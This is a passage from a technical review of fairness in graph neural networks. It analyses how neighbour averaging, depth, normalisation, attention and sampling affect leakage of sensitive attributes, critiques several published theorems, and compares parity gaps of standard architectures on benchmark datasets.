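The assumption that friends' incomes are unrelated apart from gender is probably the least realistic. Friends often have similar jobs, and in German, Bail and Credit the edges exist because the records are similar. Noise that neighbours share does not average out. If the correlation between any two incomes in a neighbourhood is $\rho$ within a gender, the factor becomes

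$$R_\rho = \frac{1+d(2h-1)}{\sqrt{(d+1)(1+d\rho)}}$$

With 15 friends and $\rho = 0.3$, $R_\rho$ is 1.5 at $h = 0.95$, where the original formula gives 3.6. At $h = 0.72$ it falls from 1.9 to 0.8, so averaging makes a node reveal less about its group rather than more. Adding neighbours also eventually makes little difference, because $R_\rho$ approaches $(2h-1)/\sqrt{\rho}$ as their number grows. The Pokec figures above are therefore probably too high, and Jiang and colleagues' findings about size and density are weaker than they seem, because their model also assumes independence within groups.

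### Lin and colleagues' theorem

Lin and colleagues offer a different explanation of amplification. They divide each representation into a fair part and a "bias residual", the part responsible for unfair predictions. Each group's residuals have a centroid, meaning their average position. The measure of bias is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert b_i-\mu(i)\rVert^2\big]}$$

where $b_i$ is the residual of node $i$ and $\mu(i)$ is the centroid of its group. Bias is high when members of a group cluster tightly around their centroid. The reasoning is that two tight clusters overlap less than two loose ones, so a classifier can tell the groups apart more easily.

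By their theorem, one round of plain averaging multiplies the expected squared distance by the average of $1/d$, where $d$ here counts the node itself as well as its neighbours. Distances shrink, so bias grows by this measure. (The inequality printed with the theorem is reversed, which must be a misprint.) In the loan example, this is the usual reduction in noise from averaging. With 15 friends, the variance falls to one sixteenth and the measured bias rises sixteenfold.

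Tighter clusters overlap less only if they stay the same distance apart. Lin and colleagues state that each group's centroid stays where it was, but their proof covers only the average over all nodes, which can stay fixed while the two groups move towards each other. In the loan example, the overall average is zero before and after averaging, whatever $h$ is. The distance between the group means, however, is multiplied by $[1+d(2h-1)]/(d+1)$, which equals 1 only when $h = 1$, meaning all neighbours share a group. Their claim is nearly true at $h = 0.95$, where 91% of the distance remains, but badly wrong at $h = 0.60$, where 25% remains.

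Lin and colleagues' amplification theorem also assumes a random graph in which every pair of nodes is equally likely to have an edge, so there is no homophily. With equal groups and 15 neighbours, averaging in such a graph shrinks the distance between the centroids to 6% of its original value. Leakage therefore falls, with the best guess of gender dropping from 60% to 52% accuracy, even though bias by the distance-based measure becomes sixteen times as high.

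The measure is flawed because it considers the spread within groups but ignores the distance between them. Halving every number in a representation would quadruple the measured bias without making any node's group easier to guess. The measure also gives the same result for every value of $h$, so the theorem cannot support the paper's main explanation, that bias grows when a node's neighbours come unequally from the two groups. That explanation is correct in most cases, but it follows from how the centroids move.

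Another result in the same paper does account for this movement. Lin and colleagues show that the two groups end up with the same centroid if every neighbourhood, counting the node itself, contains the groups in the same proportions. If each neighbourhood is split evenly, an applicant with 15 friends has 7 of the same gender and 8 of the other. This matches the formula for $R$, which gives exactly zero at $h = 7/15$. Their repair method is designed to produce this kind of balance, so it does not depend on the flawed premise.

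### FairSIN's argument

*FairSIN* uses a different update. It adds the average of the neighbours' features to the node's own features, which keep their full weight:

$$x_i' = x_i + x_i^{neigh}$$

In a GCN with plain averaging, by contrast, a node with 15 neighbours contributes only one sixteenth of its own average.

The argument starts from conditional entropy, which falls as leakage rises. To estimate it, *FairSIN* assumes a linear function that gives each node a score for each group and scores the true group higher on average. The theorem states that the expected difference between the two scores grows after the update if neighbours are more likely than not to share the node's group. In the notation of the loan example, the difference is multiplied by $2h$, which is above 1 whenever $h$ is above one half.

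*FairSIN* concludes from this that the predictor can identify the group more accurately. This does not always follow, because the theorem accounts for the average scores but not the noise around them. Doubling every feature, for example, would double the difference between the scores without making the groups easier to tell apart. Adding the neighbours' average also multiplies the noise by $\sqrt{1+1/d}$, so separability is multiplied by $2h/\sqrt{1+1/d}$. With a single neighbour, leakage rises only if $h$ is above 0.71. With 15 neighbours the threshold drops to 0.52, so the conclusion is nearly right for nodes with many neighbours.

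The table compares the two updates for the loan example, again with 15 friends and a starting accuracy of 60%.

| *h* | Best guess after plain averaging | Best guess after *FairSIN*'s update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 82% | 68% |
| 0.72 | 68% | 64% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 61% |
| 0.50 | 52% | 60% |
| 0.10 | 75% | 52% |

Keeping the node's own features at full weight makes the result less extreme in a homophilous graph, because the neighbours no longer dominate. When most friends have the other gender, the same graph can reduce leakage in one architecture and increase it in another. The friends' incomes nearly cancel the applicant's own in *FairSIN*'s update, whereas in a plain average they outweigh it and reveal gender in reverse.

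*FairSIN* also tests its claim by training one predictor of the sensitive attribute on the raw features and another on the updated features. The average probability assigned to the true group is higher after the update. This agrees with the theorem and avoids the scaling problem, because each set of features has its own predictor. But average probability is an imperfect substitute for conditional entropy, which *FairSIN* avoided because the logarithm caused numerical problems. Suppose a predictor picks the right group 60% of the time. If it always assigns 60% probability to the group it picks, its average probability for the true group is 0.52. If it always assigns 100%, the average is 0.60, although its picks are no more accurate. Some of the measured increase could therefore come from greater confidence, and comparing the two predictors' accuracy would be a better test.

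## How depth, normalisation, attention and sampling change the spread

The calculations so far cover one round of averaging, but most GNNs run two or more. Designers also choose how to weight the neighbours, how many of them to use and whether to keep a node's own features separate. They usually make these choices to improve accuracy, but each one also changes how much information about a node's group the final representation contains.

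### More rounds of averaging

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, analyse how repeated averaging affects two equal-sized classes of nodes. They assume normally distributed features and random edges, with probability $p$ within a class and $q$ between classes. Each round of averaging multiplies the distance between the class means by $(p-q)/(p+q)$, which equals $2h-1$. They call this effect "mixing" and the reduction in noise "denoising". Denoising is useful in their setting, where the classes are the labels a model has to predict, but it increases leakage when the classes are sensitive groups.

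Each round shrinks the distance between the means by the same proportion. The noise shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly, because neighbourhoods overlap. In the second round, an applicant averages over friends who have already averaged over their own friends, including the applicant. The same incomes are therefore counted repeatedly, and repeated incomes cancel less noise than new ones would.

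The table shows the loan example over several rounds of a GCN's plain averaging. As before, each person has 15 friends in exactly the expected mix. Friendships are otherwise random, and the network is very large.

| Rounds | Noise left | Best guess, *h* = 0.60 | *h* = 0.72 | *h* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 25% | 60% | 68% | 82% |
| 2 | 9% | 57% | 74% | 99% |
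| 3 | 3.6% | 54% | 77% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 52% | 79% | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 0.3% | 51% | 80% | over 99.9% |

At $h = 0.72$, leakage rises until the sixth round and then falls, and by the twentieth the best guess of gender is right only about two thirds of the time. With 15 friends per person, this pattern stops near $h = 0.75$. Above that, the noise always shrinks faster than the distance between the means, so further rounds keep making gender easier to guess. Leakage in real networks would probably peak earlier than the table suggests, because people's mixes of friends vary and friends of friends are often friends already.

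Oversmoothing is the tendency of all representations to become alike as layers accumulate. It may eventually erase group membership too. Wu and colleagues show that the variance of the noise never falls below $1/N$ of its original value in a network of $N$ nodes, while the distance between the means keeps shrinking towards zero. By their measure, accuracy must therefore eventually fall, even at $h = 0.95$.

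But the noise left at that point is a single shift that all nodes share. The shift counts in their measure because they fix the classifier's threshold in advance. Someone who fits a probe to the same network can move the threshold to compensate. In a strongly divided network, representations can therefore be almost identical and still differ mainly by group, at least until the differences become too small for the computer's arithmetic to resolve.

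Pérez-Peralta and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by treating message passing as the spread of heat. Differences between neighbours fade quickly, while patterns that change little along edges fade slowly. If group membership is one of the patterns that fade slowly, the bias persists. They also measured how much each client's representation differed from its neighbours' at each layer of a network on the German dataset. As they added layers, the distributions of this measure for the two age groups moved slightly apart.

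#### What experiments on depth have measured

Wu and colleagues estimate that the best number of layers grows no faster than $\log N/\log\log N$, which they put at about 8 for a million nodes. That figure is only an order of magnitude, because the bound omits a constant and the 8 comes from base-10 logarithms (natural logarithms give 5). Their simulations still support the general picture. With 2,000 nodes and a feature exactly as informative as income in the loan example, accuracy peaked after more layers when the communities were more strongly divided.

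*Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers* (2024) reports a similar pattern on real graphs. Accuracy peaked mildly at 4 to 6 layers when label homophily was high and fell steadily with depth when it was low.

These experiments measure accuracy, and nobody appears to have published a comparable curve for the parity gap of an ordinary GNN. The closest result is in *FairSample* (2024), where adding layers could reduce the gap. However, that model is trained with a penalty on the gap, and the proposed explanation is that a deeper network can satisfy the penalty more easily because it can draw more complicated decision boundaries. The result is therefore weak evidence about networks trained without such a penalty.

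Anyone who runs the missing experiment will have to watch for failed training, because a network that fails to train often puts everyone in the same class, which gives a parity gap of zero. Wu and colleagues compared networks with and without learned weights in each layer on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. The two did about equally well when shallow, but beyond ten layers the networks with learned weights were much worse, although in theory they are just as capable. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues used networks of only two to five layers on German, and two of their standard models still assigned every client to the smaller class, with an accuracy of 29% and no parity gap.

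*Graph Neural Networks Do Not Always Oversmooth* (2024) identifies a range of weights for which very deep networks avoid oversmoothing. Their nodes stay distinct, and the remaining differences contain information about the structure of the graph. The demonstration uses 100 nodes in two communities. If the communities were sensitive groups, the remaining information would probably include group membership.

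### Mixing the original features back in

APPNP is a GNN that limits oversmoothing by returning to the starting point in every round. As Kariotakis and Konar describe it, an MLP first computes a representation $H^{(0)}$ from each node's own features. Then each round averages over neighbours and mixes the starting representation back in with weight $g$:

$$H^{(t+1)} = (1-g)\,S\,H^{(t)} + g\,H^{(0)}$$

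where $S$ is the matrix of averaging weights. After many rounds the result settles at $g\,[I-(1-g)S]^{-1}H^{(0)}$.

To see what this does to group information, give every man the value +1 and every woman −1. If everyone has the same mix of friends, averaging returns this pattern multiplied by a constant, which is its eigenvalue $e$. In the loan example at $h = 0.95$, $e$ is 0.91. A pattern with no relation to the edges, such as a typical individual quirk of income, consists mostly of components with eigenvalues near 0. APPNP keeps each component by the factor

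$$\frac{g}{1-(1-g)\,e}$$

With $g = 0.1$, APPNP preserves 53% of the strength of a group pattern with eigenvalue 0.9 and 10% of the strength of a pattern with eigenvalue 0, a ratio of 5.3. With $g = 0.3$, it preserves 81% and 30%, a ratio of 2.7. At $g = 1$, the ratio is 1 and the model is just the MLP. Wu and colleagues' formula for the distance between class means under this scheme is the same expression in different notation.

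In a strongly homophilous network, a larger $g$ reduces leakage because, although it preserves more of the distance between men and women, it preserves even more of the individual noise. On the same assumptions as the table, with $h = 0.95$, the best guess of gender is right 88% of the time for $g = 0.1$ and 73% for $g = 0.3$, compared with 99% after two rounds of plain averaging.

This agrees with Wu and colleagues' results for labels. In their simulations, APPNP degraded less than plain averaging at great depth, but its best accuracy was lower on larger graphs and on graphs with stronger communities because it denoises too little. Weaker denoising lowers accuracy when the communities are labels, but it reduces leakage when they are sensitive groups. However, a label that follows the edges as closely as the group does has the same eigenvalue, so $g$ weakens both signals equally.

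Choosing $g$ separately from the other settings may also be unwise. *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks* (2025) studies GCNs with skip connections, which also carry earlier representations forward. It considers connection strength, depth and regularisation (a penalty on large weights) together because they interact in limiting oversmoothing.

### Normalisation and sums

If everyone has the same number of friends, row normalisation, symmetric normalisation and a plain sum differ at most by a constant factor and leak equally. They leak different amounts when people in one group have more friends than people in the other.

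Suppose there are as many men as women, each man has 15 friends and each woman has 3, friendships are otherwise random, and everyone has the feature value 1. Row normalisation leaves this value at 1 for everyone. Symmetric normalisation changes it to an average of 1.16 for men and 0.69 for women, with no man below 1 and no woman above 1. Summing gives 16 for every man and 4 for every woman. One round of symmetric normalisation or summing is therefore enough to reveal gender almost perfectly, even though the original feature contained no information about it and people have no preference for friends of their own gender. Row normalisation can still leak the number of friends through the spread of the averages, as the earlier example of incomes showed, but much less.

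There is little direct evidence on how much the choice between row and symmetric normalisation matters in trained models. Lin and colleagues compared the two only inside their own repair method. On Pokec-z, the parity gap was 0.7 points with row normalisation and 1.5 with symmetric. On NBA, it was 3.9 and 3.5, respectively. The differences are small and in opposite directions.

*GRAPHGINI* (2024) compares an untreated GCN with an untreated GIN, which sums neighbours' representations instead of averaging them. On the Credit dataset, GIN's score for individual unfairness, which concerns whether similar people get similar outputs, was three times the GCN's (120 against 39). On the Income dataset, it was nearly eight times as high. GIN also ranked people slightly more accurately on both. Part of the increase in unfairness scores may just reflect that sums produce larger numbers than averages.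 The scores also don't measure the parity gap, since a model can treat similar people alike and still favour one group.

### Attention and sampling

A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour by comparing the node's representation with the neighbour's. The weights still add up to 1, but they can change the effective homophily of the network. In the loan example at $h = 0.72$, plain averaging allows a guess that is right 68% of the time. If attention gives the applicant and same-gender friends twice the weight of other friends, the figure rises to 75%. If it instead gives friends of the other gender twice the weight, the figure falls to 56%.

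Neither shift requires gender in the data, but the representations must contain enough information about it for attention to distinguish the friends by gender. In the first layer of the loan example, attention can do little because income is a poor clue to gender. In the second layer, the incomes are already averages and reveal more about gender, so attention can favour one group more strongly. Whether it does depends on which neighbours help to predict repayment.

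Sampling has a more predictable effect. GraphSAGE, another standard GNN, was designed for large graphs and can average over a random sample of neighbours instead of all of them. With 3 sampled friends instead of 15 and $h = 0.95$, averaging only halves the noise, and the accuracy of the best guess of gender drops from 82% to 68%. If a bank trains on samples but scores applicants using all their friends, or averages the scores over many samples, most of the leakage returns.

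### Keeping a node's own features separate

GraphSAGE also differs from the GCN in how it treats the node itself. It passes the node's own representation and the neighbours' average to the next step as two separate inputs with their own weights. Someone who sees both can always ignore the neighbours, so the best guess can never be worse than with the node's features alone. For the loan example without sampling, the factor by which separability changes is

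$$\sqrt{1+d(2h-1)^2}$$

| *h* | Best guess from a GCN's average | Best guess from separate inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 82% | 82% |
| 0.72 | 68% | 69% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 62% |
| 0.50 | 52% | 60% |
| 0.10 | 75% | 79% |

A GCN hides some of the gender information when friendships are nearly random, but GraphSAGE never does. However, these figures describe only the information available in the inputs. Training may lead a model to predict repayment from the difference between an applicant's income and their friends' incomes, for example, but a single GCN layer cannot compute this difference because it applies the same weights to the applicant and their friends.

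For this reason, most GNNs for heterophilous graphs, where neighbours tend to have different labels, keep a node's own representation separate from those of its neighbours. H2GCN also keeps one-step neighbours separate from two-step neighbours. LINKX processes the edges and the features in separate parts of the model before combining them.

Loveland, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods*, compared three models that assume homophily (including GCN and GAT) with four built for heterophily (including GraphSAGE and H2GCN). On Pokec-n, with region as the sensitive attribute, the average parity gap was 6 points for the homophily models and 1 point for the heterophily models, which were also more accurate. On NBA, the heterophily models had a smaller parity gap (4 points versus 8) but a larger opportunity gap (11 points versus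 6). The researchers consider NBA, a graph of 403 players, too small to support conclusions, which seems right.

They also generated graphs of 1,000 nodes and gradually weakened the features as clues to the group. When sensitive homophily was high, the gaps of the models that assume homophily hardly fell, even when the clues had only a quarter of their original strength. This fits the earlier calculation that averaging amplifies weak clues most. Because they report averages over each family of models, it is unclear which part of the second family's design made its gaps smaller.

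Later comparisons are less favourable to the heterophily models. *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness* (Loveland and Koutra, 2024) tested GCN, GraphSAGE and LINKX on three new datasets. On a version of Pokec in which the sensitive attribute is gender and the model predicts one of five jobs, LINKX's parity gap was 7 points lower than the GCN's, but GraphSAGE's was 19 points higher. On the other two, a crowdsourcing platform and a Facebook network of students, GraphSAGE was slightly better than the GCN and LINKX was 4 points worse.

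They then tested the models on nodes whose share of same-label neighbours was unusual in the training data. On the Pokec version, the gap rose by 6 points for LINKX, 12 for the GCN and 23 for GraphSAGE. LINKX and GraphSAGE both keep the node separate from its neighbours, so that alone cannot explain such different results.

### Graph transformers

A graph transformer lets every node attend to every other node, not only its neighbours. If attention were uniform, every node would receive the same average over the whole network, and that average would reveal nothing about the node's group. In practice attention is uneven, and designers usually add inputs that describe a node's position in the network, often the slow patterns that Pérez-Peralta and colleagues identify as carriers of group bias. A transformer can therefore take in group membership directly, without any neighbour averaging.

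The size of the effect is unclear because none of the comparisons of standard architectures here includes a graph transformer. Researchers have nevertheless started to design fair graph transformers, such as FairGT and FairGP. According to Kariotakis and Konar, FairGP works by partitioning the graph.

### Parity gaps of the standard architectures

Lin and colleagues (2023) and Pérez-Peralta and colleagues (2026) each used a single procedure to measure several standard architectures. The table gives the parity gaps in percentage points. Compas is a set of US criminal records in which race is the sensitive attribute, the label is whether a person reoffended within two years, and edges connect people with similar records.

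| Dataset | Source | GCN | GraphSAGE | GAT | H2GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | Lin and colleagues | 8.9 | 7.1 | 11.6 | – |
| NBA | Lin and colleagues | 4.0 | 7.8 | 6.0 | – |
| Bail | Lin and colleagues | 8.5 | 9.0 | 7.5 | – |
| Credit | Lin and colleagues | 17.9 | 13.8 | 10.9 | – |
| Pokec-z (7,659 users) | Pérez-Peralta and colleagues | 2.3 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Pokec-n (6,185 users) | Pérez-Peralta and colleagues | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
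| Compas | Pérez-Peralta and colleagues | 30.0 | 48.5 | 44.4 | 21.7 |

Each of the four architectures has the smallest gap in at least one row, so none is always the fairest. GAT, for example, has the largest gap on Pokec-z but the smallest on Credit. Loveland and colleagues found that heterophily models had an advantage on Pokec-n, but it nearly disappears in the newer comparison, where all four models are within a point of each other. This may be partly because the newer sample has less than a tenth as many users.

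Many of the differences are too small to interpret. On the full Pokec-z, the GCN and GraphSAGE are less than 2 points apart, while each varies by more than 2 points between runs. The differences on Credit are much larger than the variation between runs, so the choice of architecture clearly matters there.

How Pérez-Peralta and colleagues chose their models also affects their figures. They searched over many settings and kept the most accurate version with a parity gap under 20 points on validation data, or the most accurate overall if none qualified. Their results therefore show how each architecture performs after screening for fairness. On Compas, all four models still had parity gaps above 20 points on the test data. The table omits their results for NBA and German because several of the models put everyone in one class on those datasets.

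Accuracy also complicates the ranking. On Credit, GAT's gap was 7 points smaller than the GCN's, but its accuracy was 5 points lower (70.6% against 75.8%). On Pokec-z, GAT was less accurate than the GCN and had a larger gap, while on Bail it had the highest accuracy and the smallest gap of the three. Changing the fairness measure can also reverse the order. On NBA, the GCN had the smallest parity gap in Lin and colleagues' comparison but the largest opportunity gap, at 13.1 points against 8.9 for GraphSAGE.

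## How group information in a representation becomes unequal predictions

The theorems of Jiang and colleagues and of *FairSIN* cover only leakage. A bank's decisions come later, when an output layer turns each applicant's representation into a score and a threshold turns the score into a yes or no. Even if a representation reveals gender perfectly, that information doesn't affect decisions if the output layer gives no weight to the part that reveals it.

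### Leakage limits the parity gap

Suppose half of the applicants are men, and the bank approves 70% of men and 40% of women. Someone who sees only the decisions could guess "man" for everyone approved and "woman" for everyone refused. This guess is right for 70% of men and 60% of women, or 65% of applicants. Because the decisions depend only on the representations, the best guess from the representations must be right at least as often. In general, if the best possible guess is right with probability $a$, then

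$$\Delta_{SP} \le 2a - 1$$

For groups of unequal size, $a$ is the average of the guess's accuracy in the two groups. In the loan example, the best guess from income alone is right 60% of the time, so no rule based on income can have a parity gap above 20 points. One round of averaging at $h = 0.95$ raises the accuracy to 82% and the limit to about 64 points. A probe that performs badly doesn't guarantee a limit on the gap, because a better probe might recover more group information.

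The actual gap can be far below the limit, so the two can move in opposite directions, as they probably did on Bail.

### Why training uses the group signal

Training pushes the output layer to use group membership when doing so helps predict the label. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women would repay a loan, and each applicant's representation contains their gender and one other clue about whether they would repay. The clue averages +1 for applicants who would repay and −1 for those who would not, with normally distributed noise. The table compares the most accurate rule that ignores gender with the most accurate rule that uses it.

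| Noise in the clue | Accuracy without gender | Accuracy with gender | Parity gap without gender | Parity gap with gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 97.8% | 19 points | 20 points |
| 1 | 84.1% | 84.6% | 14 points | 23 points |
| 2 | 69.1% | 70.5% | 8 points | 35 points |

The true repayment rates of men and women differ by 20 points. In the last row, using gender adds 1.4 points of accuracy and more than quadruples the parity gap. The opportunity gap rises from zero to 28 points, because the bank now approves 82% of the men who would repay but only 54% of the women who would. Training that rewards only accuracy will favour the rule that uses gender, despite these larger gaps. The weaker the personal clue, the more the most accurate rule depends on gender. With no personal clue, that rule would approve every man and refuse every woman.

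The gap also changes when the rule ignores gender. A better clue raises it from 8 points to 19, because decisions then match the labels more closely, and the labels differ between the groups. This may be why the GCN's parity gap on Bail is close to the gap in the labels, although the MLP's accuracy there was competitive.

Using the group signal can also make decisions more equal. If men earn more than women but repay loans no more often, a model can use gender to correct for the difference in income.

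### A bound on the gap in average scores

Kariotakis and Konar limit a related quantity, the score gap, which is the difference between two groups' average predicted probabilities. For a classifier with two classes, they prove that

$$|\bar p_0 - \bar p_1| \le \frac{L}{\sqrt 2}\Big(\lVert W\rVert_2\,\delta + 2\max_k \sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(W C_k W^\top)}\Big)$$

Here $\bar p_k$ is the average score in group $k$, $\delta$ is the distance between the group means of the final representations, and $C_k$ is the covariance within group $k$. $W$ contains the output layer's weights, and $\lVert W\rVert_2$ is the most they can stretch a vector. $L$ limits how steeply the function that produces the probabilities can rise, and is 1/2 for softmax, the usual choice. The first term in the brackets measures the distance between the groups, and the second measures the spread within them.

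The proof bounds the difference between the men's and women's average scores in three steps. It first replaces the men's average score with the score of an "average man", whose representation is the men's mean. These two scores can differ because softmax is nonlinear, but the difference is at most proportional to the spread among men. Next, the scores of the average man and the average woman differ by at most an amount proportional to $\delta$. Finally, the difference between the average woman's score and the women's average score is at most proportional to the spread among women.

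If each representation is a single number that serves as the log-odds of approval, the bound becomes $\tfrac14(\delta+2s)$, where $s$ is the larger of the two groups' standard deviations.

An earlier bound by Kose and Shen, for an attention-based network called FairGAT, has the same first term. Its second term, the spread term, is the largest deviation of any node from its group mean, multiplied by the square root of the number of nodes. Kariotakis and Konar prove that their bound is never looser than this one if there are at least as many nodes as classes. By their argument, their spread term for two classes on Pokec-z is at least 184 times smaller than Kose and Shen's.

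The new bound is still loose. It reaches 100 percentage points, and so no longer limits anything, once the log-odds within a group have a standard deviation of 2. That much variation is ordinary for a useful classifier. If the scores centre on 50%, about a third of them lie below 12% or above 88%.

### Average scores and thresholded decisions

A smaller spread within each group lowers the bound, which seems desirable, but it is harmful in the theory of leakage because tighter groups are easier to tell apart.

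Suppose each representation is one number, with a mean of +0.1 for men and −0.1 for women. The bank approves everyone whose number is above 0, which corresponds to a score above 50%. In the table, the means stay fixed and only the spread within each group changes.

| Spread | Best guess of gender is right | Bound on the score gap | Actual score gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 55 points | 4.1 points | 8 points |
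| 0.3 | 63% | 20 points | 4.9 points | 26 points |
| 0.1 | 84% | 10 points | 5.0 points | 68 points |
| 0.05 | 98% | 7.5 points | 5.0 points | 95 points |

When the spread falls from 1 to 0.05, the bank's approval rate rises from 54% to 98% for men and falls from 46% to 2% for women. The average scores hardly change. In the last row, a typical man scores 52.5% and a typical woman 47.5%, which are nearly equal but on opposite sides of the threshold.

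The two theories therefore concern different quantities. Average scores depend mainly on the distance between the means, while leakage and the share of people above a threshold depend on that distance relative to the spread. This makes a small spread around different means harmful when a bank makes yes-or-no decisions. In this example, the parity gap equals its limit of $2a-1$ because the rule for approving people is also the best rule for guessing that they are men.

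The bound does not even track the score gap here. It falls from 55 points to 7.5 while the score gap rises slightly.

The score gap would equal the gap in decisions if the bank approved each applicant at random, with a probability equal to their score. Kariotakis and Konar make this point about Kose and Shen's result and call the score gap a "soft" version of the parity gap. Their own classification experiments measure thresholded decisions, which their bound does not cover.

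No bound of this form could cover decisions. Dividing every representation in the example by ten shrinks the distance, the spread and the bound to a tenth, but every decision stays the same. Scores can also differ between groups when decisions don't. If every man scores 90% and every woman 60%, the score gap is 30 points, but a threshold of 50% approves everyone.

#### When only the spreads differ

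Kariotakis and Konar point out that spread can also affect decisions when the group means are equal. In the earlier example of equal incomes but unequal numbers of friends (15 for men, 3 for women), averaging leaves a standard deviation of 0.25 among men and 0.5 among women. A bank that approves only people whose average is above +0.5 accepts 2% of men and 16% of women. If it lowers the threshold to −0.5, it accepts 98% of men and 84% of women. The same representations therefore lead to decisions that favour women under the strict threshold and men under the lenient one.

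The parity gap in this example comes from the difference between the two groups' spreads, but the bound grows with the size of those spreads. If both groups had the same distribution, the gap would be zero at any threshold, but the bound would still be large if that distribution were wide.

### Predicting a number instead of a class

In node regression the model predicts a quantity, such as a credit score, and the output layer is linear. Kariotakis and Konar's bound on the difference between the groups' average predictions is then just

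$$\lVert W\rVert_2\,\delta$$

The spread does not affect the average prediction because the average of a linear function's outputs equals the function applied to the average input. Equal group means therefore guarantee equal average predictions. Consistent with this, when Kariotakis and Konar used their FairProp method to force the means to be equal, the gap in average predictions was zero on all three regression datasets, while parity gaps of 0.2 to 3.5 points remained in classification.

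Two groups can have the same average prediction but very different distributions of predictions. Park and Lim (2025), in *FnRGNN*, distinguish mean parity, where the averages are equal, from distributional parity, where the whole distributions match. They measure distributional parity by the difference in variance and by the Wasserstein distance. For groups of equal size, the Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which predictions would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's.

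In one of their comparisons on Pokec-z, five models predict how complete a user's profile is, with region as the sensitive attribute. A GCN trained to match the group averages had the smallest difference in averages, at 0.008, but the largest difference in variance, at 0.107, compared with 0.003 for the best model. Applying a cut-off to such predictions can turn the difference in variance into a parity gap, as it did for the strict and lenient banks.

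### Which people the gap affects

A network's overall parity gap may come mostly from nodes in certain positions. To look for such nodes, Loveland and colleagues sorted the nodes in their synthetic graphs by local label homophily and local group homophily.

Models that assume homophily fell furthest behind models built for heterophily where the two kinds of local homophily diverged, with a parity gap 18 points worse and an opportunity gap 35 points worse. For example, a woman who would repay might have friends who are nearly all women, few of whom would repay. The average over her friends clearly indicates her gender but misleads the model about repayment. This resembles the last row of the table on training, where a weak personal clue made the best rule depend heavily on gender. Consistent with this example, the disadvantage was greater when one group was three times as likely to have a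 given label.

The sizes of these local gaps are uncertain because each graph had only about 250 test nodes, divided among up to 25 types of neighbourhood. If one type contains five men and five women, and the model approves each person with probability one half, chance alone produces an average gap of 25 percentage points. Pooling the graphs would reduce this noise, and comparing two kinds of model on the same people also removes some of it.

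### Loveland and Koutra's theorem

Loveland and Koutra examine what happens to people whose local label homophily differs from that of the training graph. They use a model with one linear layer that adds each node's features to those of its neighbours. Each node's features contain a label signal of average strength $\mu_l$ and a group signal of average strength $\mu_s$. The sign of each signal shows the node's label or group.

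The training data are as biased as possible. Of the $n$ training nodes, $k$ have label 0 and belong to group 0, and the rest have label 1 and belong to group 1. Because label and group always match, both the label signal and the group signal in the representation predict the training labels, and the model divides its weight between them in proportion to their strengths.

The theorem compares two new people who both have label 0 but belong to different groups. Both have $d$ neighbours and local homophily $h+\alpha$, where $h$ is the level in the training graph. The difference between their expected outputs for the correct label is

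$$\frac{k}{n}\cdot\frac{\mu_s^2}{\mu_l^2+\mu_s^2}\cdot\frac{1+d(2h+2\alpha-1)}{1+d(2h-1)}$$

(The steps of the proof lead to twice this amount, but the missing factor does not affect what follows.)

The formula does not support Loveland and Koutra's conclusion that the gap grows as $\alpha$ moves away from zero in either direction. At $\alpha = 0$ the last fraction equals 1, so the gap is already positive for someone with a perfectly typical neighbourhood, because the training data is biased. The person from group 1 has a label clue that points to label 0 and a group clue that points to label 1, and if the clues are equally strong, the model has no basis for choosing between them.

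When a graph differs from the training graph, the difference multiplies this existing gap. Suppose each person has 15 neighbours, and in the training graph 11 of them are like that person.

| Similar neighbours, out of 15 | Gap, as a multiple of the gap at 11 |
|---|---|
| 15 | 2 |
| 11 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 |
| 0 | −1.75 |

The gap disappears when the number of similar neighbours falls from 11 to 7, where $R$ is also zero. Below 7, the gap favours the other group. The gap is larger in size than the original only for people with more than 11 similar neighbours or fewer than 3.

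The theorem also shows less about label homophily than its wording suggests. In the proof, neighbours who share a person's label always share their group too, so $\alpha$ changes both kinds of homophily at once. If the two vary separately, the gap depends only on local group homophily, because the two people being compared have the same label clues and receive the same ones from their neighbours.

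Finally, the theorem concerns outputs, and different outputs can still lead to the same decision. If the label clue is stronger than the group clue, the expected outputs lead to the same decision for both people at every value of $\alpha$. The model classifies both correctly when they have more than seven similar neighbours and both wrongly when they have fewer. Any parity gap would then have to come from noise around the expected outputs, and the theorem leaves out that noise.

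### Measurements on unusual neighbourhoods

Loveland and Koutra built three datasets for their experiments because they found that existing ones either varied too little in local homophily or were incompletely documented.

| Dataset | Nodes | Label | Sensitive attribute | Same-label edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolokers-Fair | 11,758 crowd workers | banned or not | English or another main language | 0.58 |
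| FB-Penn94-Fair | 7,016 students | one of five majors | gender | 0.39 |
| Pokec-Fair | 69,949 users | one of five jobs | gender | 0.38 |

Tolokers-Fair is described as homophilous, and FB-Penn94-Fair and Pokec-Fair as heterophilous, but the homophily expected by chance is at least 0.50 with two labels, as in Tolokers-Fair, and can be as low as 0.20 with five, as in the other two. Adjusted homophily is therefore at most 0.16 for Tolokers-Fair, 0.24 for FB-Penn94-Fair and 0.23 for Pokec-Fair, so the two graphs described as heterophilous may be more homophilous than Tolokers-Fair.

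To create a shift between training and test data, they grouped nodes by local label homophily. In a random split, the training and test sets contain the same mix of homophily levels. In the shifted split, nodes with common levels go mostly to the training set and nodes with rare levels mostly to the test set. They trained seven models on each split: GCN, GraphSAGE, LINKX, and two versions each of FairGNN and NIFTY, which are methods for training fairer GNNs. They then subtracted the parity gap of an MLP on the same split from each model's parity gap.

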